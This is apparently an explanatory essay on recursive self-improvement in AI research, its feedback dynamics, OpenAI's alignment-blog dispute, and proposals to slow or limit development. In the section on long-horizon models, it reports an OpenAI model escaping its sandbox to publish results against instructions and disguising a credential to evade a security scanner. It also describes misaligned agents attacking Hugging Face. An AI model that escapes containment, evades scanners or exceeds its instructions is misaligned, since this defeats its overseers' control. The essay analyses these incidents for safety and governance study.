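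However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold. The value of r is equally uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they list suggests, r would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Other estimates, for pretraining alone, go as low as 1.5-fold a year. It's possible to get either answer using only numbers from the paper.

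The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimating that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Putting METR's survey figures into Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar result, with the loop four to seven times too weak to sustain itself. The difference between the two estimates may therefore depend largely on how much one believes Anthropic's staff.

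Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments. He argues that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that each gain in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, because research has diminishing returns, and that further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. He saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think progress has accelerated, but found that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last.

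In Burtsev's model, a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against such a loop than it sounds. Seeing an acceleration wouldn't prove that the loop exists, either. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI believes its index has risen faster since early 2024. That was about a year before Claude Code existed, so AI coding agents can't have started the faster trend. Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

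### Where the loop could leak

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but doesn't expect a fast take-off. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he sets three conditions for RSI. Models must keep producing better models in a closed loop, each round must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects all three to fail because of friction.

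He argues that AI is good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. The weak-supervision project fits his argument well, because the agents did very well on the score they were given, but the method didn't carry over cleanly to the models that mattered.

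Lambert also thinks that adding agents soon stops helping. One researcher can direct three or four very effectively, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects agents that direct other agents to run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. His last source of friction is that people will still decide who gets the compute, and they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth of it for unsupervised experiments.

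Lambert writes that, in hindsight, progress will seem more linear than exponential, but that depends on the scale. If the ECI rises by the same number of points every year, its graph is a straight line, even though under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions software efficiency or training compute has to multiply each year to produce that rise. Lambert and someone who expects steady exponential growth could therefore be describing the same future. Both would disagree with someone who expects the yearly gain in points to keep growing.

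His argument about taste and complexity is hard to test, and Anthropic's next-step results suggest that models are improving at what he expects them to lack. The limit on compute is easier to quantify. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. Even a million AI researchers would make little progress without chips to run experiments on.

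Suppose a company spends half its research budget on compute for experiments and half on researchers. Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the researchers without adding compute then helps only as much as increasing the whole research effort by about 41%. This halves λ, so an r of 1.25 falls to about 0.63 and the acceleration disappears. The reduction would be smaller if better software also let each experiment use less compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper with others, had earlier tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute, but their findings were inconclusive.

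Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, algorithmic improvements beyond a certain point are useless until the company has a bigger computer. But past progress could also have favored large runs because companies kept building bigger computers and had little reason to search for algorithms that suit small ones.

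AI might also improve some parts of training and not others. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the parts that AI can't improve. They think AI might get much better at checkable work, including optimising algorithms, without improving as quickly at messier work in the rest of the economy.

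### Replies to the doubters

In a METR research note (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper said they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

The fixed-compute model also leaves out revenue. A company with a more capable AI system earns more and can spend the money on chips, which eases that model's main bottleneck. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop along with feedback between different areas of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to growth without limit within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread quickly enough.

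This result is surprisingly strong for such a small amount of automation outside software. But it assumes that software research is fully automated, and Lambert and Anthropic disagree about whether that is close. Factories and power stations also take years to build, so the extra revenue may arrive long before the extra chips.

According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his argument on AI's progress in mathematics. He said that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that by the time he wrote, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because it rewards researchers who are extremely persistent and try a huge number of fairly easy ideas.

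He agrees with the sceptics that AI makes the easy discoveries, but he thinks there are far more of them. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for checking answers. A mathematician's idea takes almost no time or computing power to test once it is written as a formal proof, while an idea for a frontier model may need weeks on thousands of chips, and the result can still be ambiguous. A company therefore can't make ten thousand attempts at pretraining and discard the failures, as an AI can with a proof.

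### METR's report on Anthropic

A later METR report on Anthropic's progress addresses the question more directly than a productivity survey can. In its main conclusions, which Noahpinion quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR used non-public data, including Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. METR also presents the 80% as a guess. Still, it is an outside organisation's judgement of the overall pace of progress, whereas most of the earlier figures came from the companies and covered individual tasks.

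Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reported that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace of AI advancement could be twice that of 2024–2025. He thought this would mean the company had largely met its own June definition of RSI. That doesn't follow, because the definition is about autonomy, not speed. A doubling would also be well below the fourfold gain in individual output that Anthropic's researchers reported, as one would expect if much of the work they finish faster then has to wait at another stage of the process.

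The AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others shortened their forecasts after the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought they should have made it months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same thing. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a forecasting study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute combined with software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

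If METR is right, AI's contribution is now visible in Anthropic's overall pace of progress. This is good evidence for a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that r is above 1, because gradual automation with r below 1 would also speed up progress for a time, as in the 316-fold example. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether each additional point of capability adds more to research than the previous one did, and whether this continues after most of the automatable work has been automated.

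The AI companies could provide much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how their research spending divides between people, data, experiments and inference (running models), and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much the companies spend on inference for research. Its share of research spending is probably changing quickly, since OpenAI said in July that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Until a company publishes these figures over several generations of models, its own researchers are much better placed than the public to notice if the loop starts to sustain itself.

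## The December 2025 dispute over OpenAI's alignment blog

If a company's own researchers are likely to be the first to notice a self-sustaining loop, their plans for responding to it matter. OpenAI's safety researchers explained part of their thinking in December 2025, after starting a blog whose first sentence mentioned developing and deploying AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The short, polite argument that followed was about whether a safety team should first ask how to build such a system safely or whether anyone can do so.

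### The November statement

OpenAI had published its general position, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), on 6 November, nine days after the livestream in which it gave target dates for an AI research intern and an AI researcher. It described the systems of the time as closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than to 20%. This estimate is hard to interpret because the company didn't say what was missing, and choosing what to work on could be most of the difficulty.

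The statement is mainly about policy, and it covers two ways AI might develop. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, OpenAI thought ordinary policy should be able to cope, and it wanted minimal extra regulation for systems about as capable as those of the time. If superintelligence arrives faster than anything society has seen, OpenAI didn't expect typical regulation to do much. It thought companies would then probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, including on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI has since become more supportive of regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

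One paragraph of OpenAI's November statement became important in December. In it, OpenAI wrote that safety and alignment research could help with "global decisions", such as whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to RSI. The company also said it was obvious that nobody should "deploy" a superintelligent system without a reliable way to align and control it.

OpenAI described slowing down as a decision for the whole field, without promising to do so itself. Its research would contribute evidence, but it didn't say who would decide or what evidence would be enough. There is a reasonable argument for making the decision collectively, since a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. But this leaves open what OpenAI would do if its own evidence looked bad and nobody else stopped.

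### Habryka's objection

The blog opened on 1 December. Naomi Bashkansky, of OpenAI's alignment team, introduced it in *Announcing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. She wrote that OpenAI did more safety research than she had expected when she joined, but that much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog.

*Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted its opening sentence in a comment. In the version he quoted, OpenAI researches "how we can develop and deploy increasingly capable AI", in particular AI capable of RSI.

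His reaction was "Wait, what, why?" He liked the idea of a blog, and thought that if this was OpenAI's position, it was good to say so plainly. But he had hoped that at least the safety team would try to find out whether RSI could be built safely, and would argue strongly against building it if it couldn't. He had assumed this was one of the team's main responsibilities and took the post as a sign that it wasn't. In that case, he thought, its members had some responsibility to express their concern publicly.

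Habryka may have read too much into one sentence. Its subject is OpenAI, not the safety team, and the post goes on to describe safety research as the shared work of many teams. The team could have been describing its employer's plans without endorsing them. Still, the sentence opened a blog about alignment, so it was natural to read it as a description of the alignment researchers' own aims.

A member of OpenAI's staff thanked him for pointing this out. The staff member wrote that the company had been public about its plan to build an AI scientist, but that it was crucial to do so safely, and if that wasn't possible, "we should not do it at all." They quoted the November paragraph, agreed that the post should have mentioned it, and said that OpenAI had added a link to it.

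In the current version, OpenAI writes that it researches how to "safely" develop and deploy such AI, and a footnote to that word reproduces the November paragraph in full. The staff member mentioned the link but not the word "safely". OpenAI almost certainly added the word in response, because it is missing from Habryka's quotation and nobody at OpenAI disputed that he had quoted the sentence correctly.

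The amendment addresses a slightly different complaint from the one Habryka made. Besides objecting that the post left out safety, he wanted the team to ask whether anyone could build RSI safely, and the amended sentence is still about how to do so. In practice the two questions may overlap, since people who study how to do something safely can discover that they can't. But the commitment closest to what he wanted, not building RSI at all if it can't be safe, is in the forum reply, not in the amended post or the footnote. A LessWrong comment is also much weaker than a company policy, and OpenAI could depart from it without changing any official document.

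### This path or any path

A second reply, from someone who described themselves as a safety researcher at OpenAI, tried to identify the underlying disagreement. They distinguished whether OpenAI's present path to RSI looks on track to be safe, given the evidence so far, from whether any version of RSI would be safe. They thought researchers could probably study the present path empirically, and that studying one particular approach this way was also the best way to gather evidence about RSI in general.

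They proposed measuring safety problems along the way and trying to fix them. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment when it does it with products, and here it would apply to models used inside the company. If the fixes didn't seem to be working, the researchers could keep collecting evidence of that and make the strongest case they could. They admitted that this carries more risk than working out in advance whether the project is safe, but they considered it more tractable and better suited to the skills of OpenAI's safety researchers. They ended by asking Habryka whether he knew of a different approach to the general question, but he didn't answer in the thread.

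The question was fair, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, and Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations. He doubted that people could develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he's right, settling the matter in advance may take a very long time.

The researcher's approach has a logical gap, however. One safe path is enough to prove that some version of RSI is safe, but one dangerous path is little evidence about the others unless it failed for a reason they share. So a company that studies only its present path can always respond to bad results by trying another, and may never conclude that it should stop. To reach that conclusion, it would need a more general argument or a rule for how many failures are enough.

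The general question also depends on what counts as RSI, which OpenAI didn't define in the post. In the same month, Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, proposed that AI companies should build systems that are good at doing research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments. They considered this a safer goal than self-improvement, and easier to achieve. Their proposal would count as RSI on the loose reading, but not under Anthropic's strict definition, because people remain involved. Someone could therefore answer that a safe version of RSI probably exists without saying anything about the fully autonomous kind.

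### Measuring and fixing in practice

Seven months after the exchange, OpenAI published an example of the researcher's method in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It is about a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which some staff had used under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the aim is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but under the speedrun's rules, contestants submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching the outside, and then submitted the results publicly. In another case, it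 disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

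This is fairly good evidence for the researcher's view. People learned things from using the model that their tests hadn't shown, and the repairs seem to have helped. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published how often the new safeguards caught a problem. It is also limited because OpenAI itself chose which situations to replay and rated how severe the failures were.

The speedrun case also shows that a pause can't undo what a model has already released. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but some contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record submissions cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during an outside evaluation and credited the OpenAI model's submission. The OpenAI model had therefore released an improvement in language model training against instructions, and another company's AI had built on it. This did no obvious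 harm, but if the release had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back, even by fixing the model.

The researcher's approach also requires that failures be visible. The model that disguised the credential wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. Pachocki reported that this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable, so a later model might do the same thing and leave much less evidence.

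Even accurate evidence about one model may not apply to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi accepts that AI capability may grow gradually but argues that precautions can still stop working from one model to the next, in which case a company that waits until it observes problems will respond too late. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to this worry. Pachocki wrote that the agents kept to the limit on manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Good behaviour in the situations staff had anticipated in training did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

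The meaning of "on track to be safe" is also unclear. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, had argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that nobody can judge general AI by a single outcome like "landed safely", because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. The July tests covered a model that broke out of its sandbox, but they couldn't show whether the same model would, for example, give honest advice about training its successor.

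### Who has to prove what

In many safety-critical industries, the developer has to argue that a system is safe before it goes into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case covers one system in one setting, so nobody has to decide first whether every possible version would be safe. Habryka didn't propose safety cases in the thread, but they would address much of his concern without requiring the general theory that nobody has.

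It would also reverse the default. With a safety case, the work waits until someone has shown that the next step is acceptably safe, whereas in the OpenAI researcher's version, the work continues unless someone shows that the fixes are failing. The two approaches agree when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, as it probably will be most of the time, only the researcher's version lets the work continue. I suspect this difference matters more than whether the team studies one path or all of them.

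The researcher's wording also implies that somebody else makes the decision. The safety team would present a compelling case to the company's leaders, who could agree with it and still decide that they can't stop.

By September 2026, Pachocki had moved somewhat towards Habryka's position. He wanted companies to build up safety cases step by step for more capable AI, and mandatory safety standards for continued development, not just for release. He also wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." This comes close to saying that the present path is not on track, at least at full speed. In a way it vindicates the researcher, because experience with actual models had led Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to argue for caution. But OpenAI kept directing its research towards RSI.

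### What the footnote rules out

The footnote to *Hello World* begins with OpenAI's definition of safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This makes the added word "safely" weaker than it looks. Under this definition, developing RSI safely means getting its benefits while reducing its harms, which more or less assumes that someone develops it. Deciding not to build it would avoid the harms but enable no benefits, so it fits the definition awkwardly.

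The footnote clearly rejects only deploying superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. The rest of the post is about AI capable of RSI, which needn't be superintelligent. Kaplan, for example, imagined the process starting with an AI only about as smart as its makers. A company could therefore run the whole process with systems that fall short of superintelligence, and the prohibition would apply only to the result.

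What it covers after that depends on what "deploy" means. The table assumes the company can't yet robustly align and control the system.

| What the company does | If "deploy" means offering to outsiders | If "deploy" includes use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a superintelligent system to the public | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Has staff use a superintelligent system for research | Left open | Ruled out |
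| Tests a superintelligent system before staff may use it | Left open | Unclear |
| Trains a superintelligent system | Left open | Left open |
| Uses a less capable model to build its successor | Left open | Left open |

OpenAI uses the word both ways. In September 2026 it wrote that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which treats deployment as separate from making a model larger. The amended sentence in *Hello World* also separates "develop" from "deploy". "Safely" applies to both verbs there, but the prohibition in the footnote uses only "deploy".

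But the safety researcher on LessWrong used the term "internal deployment", and so did OpenAI in July, when it described pausing its long-running model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". The concern in the internal cases is a model that gets around oversight. So OpenAI counts internal use as deployment, but its formal risk process covers only some of it.

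The broader meaning of "deploy", which includes internal use, would limit how OpenAI could use its own models. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* understood OpenAI's policy to allow it to keep using a model that it knew was scheming against people, under tight restrictions, to get alignment research out of it. This is the reader's interpretation, not OpenAI's wording. Under the broader meaning, the footnote would forbid this for a superintelligent model even if the restrictions worked, because it requires alignment as well as control.

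Training is harder to fit under either meaning, but things can go wrong before a company has deployed a model in any sense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cyber testing, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run while it strengthened its safeguards. The footnote did not require this pause.

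"Deploy" would cover internal research and testing only if it meant running a model anywhere its actions or advice could have an effect, including on its own training. A company can do that before the model is finished, as Futurism's *Creation Myth* noted of GPT-5.3-Codex. Even this broad meaning would leave out training a system that nobody has used yet, and the rule would still apply only to superintelligence. A rule meant to stop RSI that nobody can control would have to name training and internal use directly, and apply to systems capable of RSI before they become superintelligent.

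## Calls to halt or slow the work

Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules that go well beyond OpenAI's footnote, but they disagree about what to stop. Some would prohibit superintelligence, while others would restrict the use of AI systems to do AI research, or the computing power such work needs. Inside the AI companies, the most popular idea is to continue at a slower pace. The proposals that sound most drastic are not always the ones that would interrupt recursive self-improvement.

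### Prohibiting superintelligence

The best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The institute had collected about 71,000 signatures by July 2026. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

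The statement has no enforcement plan and names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists, understandably, since its organisers mainly wanted to publicise how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. But the scientific condition could be very hard to meet. As Pachocki acknowledges, there is no good theory of how models generalise, and nobody could experiment on a superintelligence while the prohibition lasted. Signatories who expected a delay of a few years may have agreed to a much longer one.

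The prohibition covers development, so it would apply even to a superintelligence that a company never released. It would still allow AI systems to build their successors, as long as none of them was superintelligent. A company might not know in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, because staff learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. An inspector would therefore need something to measure before training starts.

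A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make the ban permanent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar describing the bill's target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". By that description, whether the ban covers a model would depend partly on the company's safeguards, because one company might be able to control a model that another could not.

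Any prohibition would also delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The statement's organisers reply that AI tools can bring health and prosperity without superintelligence, but nobody knows how much medical progress would depend on it. The delay in benefits is therefore a serious objection to an indefinite ban, but a weaker one to a short pause. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

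### Limiting computing power

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has drafted an international agreement to prevent this. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous AI research. People could keep using current, safe AI applications, and the halt would last until AI development could proceed without risks such as extinction.

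The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Because the parties don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how they are used. This seems feasible for the largest runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide.

But a fixed compute limit would become less restrictive over time. If software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, then after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or stop people from finding better algorithms. MIRI's draft restricts research, but inspectors would find this harder to check than the compute limit, because a few people can work on an algorithm with far fewer chips than a frontier run requires.

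A limit on training would also still allow existing models to do research. Many copies of one model could improve code and algorithms for years without a large training run. Keep the Future Human, a set of proposals for avoiding superintelligence, would limit the compute for running models as well as for training them. It describes hardware that works only while a regulator keeps renewing its licence, and training procedures that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used. With controls like these, a regulator could slow the models doing research as well as the training of their successor.

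### Restricting AI research by AI

Some proposals name self-improvement directly. One, from a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, reads "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote it as an example of a red line, a limit that, if an AI crosses it, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its text doesn't mention self-improvement, but the organisers separately listed it as an example of a possible red line.

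Model A's 20% speed-up would satisfy the Beijing rule, because an engineer read the change and accepted it. A company could also comply by having someone approve each new model, even if that person could no longer follow the research behind it. The rule mainly stops a loop that runs without human approval. Kaplan expects people will have to decide by 2030 whether to allow roughly this kind of loop.

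Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

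The 80% result can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. They found another ten through referrals and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Their definition was also broad, covering any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, so one interviewee may have had a useful coding agent in mind and another a machine that needs no people. Even among people who took the subject this seriously, opinion was split on whether red lines were a good idea.

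One interviewee objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be fairly easy to check, but AI already writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, and people there still choose what to work on. A limit on how much AI decides would be closer to the danger, but someone would have to judge which decisions people had really made. A researcher at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

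Red lines were also difficult to time, since they could block useful work if set too early or come after the damage if set too late. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research. Governments would then know what was happening, but they would still need the power to stop it if they wanted to.

People inside the labs now share the concern. In September 2026, Pachocki and Clark co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Hinton and 19 others. Three days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI made official a commitment that had previously appeared only in the reply to Habryka on LessWrong. Lehane wrote of fully autonomous RSI that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". He didn't say who would decide whether it was safe. He also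 wrote that the work OpenAI's agents were already doing was not RSI, so the commitment didn't require the company to stop any of it.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, propose redirecting the research instead of stopping it, by building AI that works well with people. A company could do this without a treaty or a new law. But it would be hard to check whether people were contributing much, and a company might be tempted to reduce their role if it slowed the work down. A professor in Field and colleagues' study expected this to happen once AI could run whole research cycles: "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

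### The leader's best model

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a much simpler restriction, which Willison quoted on his blog. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard said that the frontier then wouldn't advance, by definition, and that no lab would gain a dangerous advantage over the others.

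The frontier could still advance. The second-placed lab could use the best model to build a better one, but it would then be the leader and have to stop, and a third lab could overtake it. Howard's rule would do more to balance power between labs than to slow progress, because a lab would lose the use of its best model for this work as soon as it took the lead. Howard himself doesn't want to slow RSI. He argued that a company that has the best model and says it wants a slowdown should begin by restricting itself.

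Anthropic had just quietly reduced how effectively its Fable 5 model helped other people with frontier model development, such as building the systems that run pretraining. The company kept using its own best model for that research. It estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. It withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

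Howard's rule is easier to state than a ban on self-improvement, but it requires someone to check what a company's staff use its model for. And if the ranking counts only released models, a lab could avoid the restriction by keeping its best model secret.

### Slowing the pace together

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. It set the demanding requirement that several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same conditions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Kaplan had explained the reasoning in February, when the company dropped a promise about pausing. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued.

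Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. The comparison supports a binding agreement, but it slightly understates the value of slowing down alone. Companies learn from each other's models and published methods, so a leader that slows down also gives its rivals less to copy.

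The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and scenarios, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. The group argues that limits in the United States alone would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The size of the effect depends on how much of their progress comes from those models. The group's larger plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI labs and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is unusual among these proposals in setting a date, which is easy to understand but somewhat arbitrary, since the necessary safety research could take less time or more.

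In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

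The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it contains no call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorsed the letter's request and thought its main value was as evidence that many people at the labs expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the consequences. Some signatories were more explicit when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people had to coordinate to slow down to survive.

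In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The evaluators are supposed to examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could help check compliance with any limit on development. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.

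He changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought a similar group could perhaps take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within six to 12 months. He still didn't want companies to halt training. In his view, proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas present models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

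### Those who refused

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can sometimes act alone, but not that every company will, or that it would continue if the delay became expensive.

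Trump's argument has some force if other countries would continue at full speed. It is less convincing if the danger is losing control of the AI, because a country gains nothing by building an AI that nobody can control. Amodei also takes the competition with China seriously. He wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent China from stealing or distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

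These measures would help the United States keep its lead while it slows down, but they make agreement with China harder. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing would have little reason to accept inspections that it believes are meant to keep China behind.

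### A speed limit

Amodei made the proposal more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research on later ones, except for safety work. The article adds that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait could also become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

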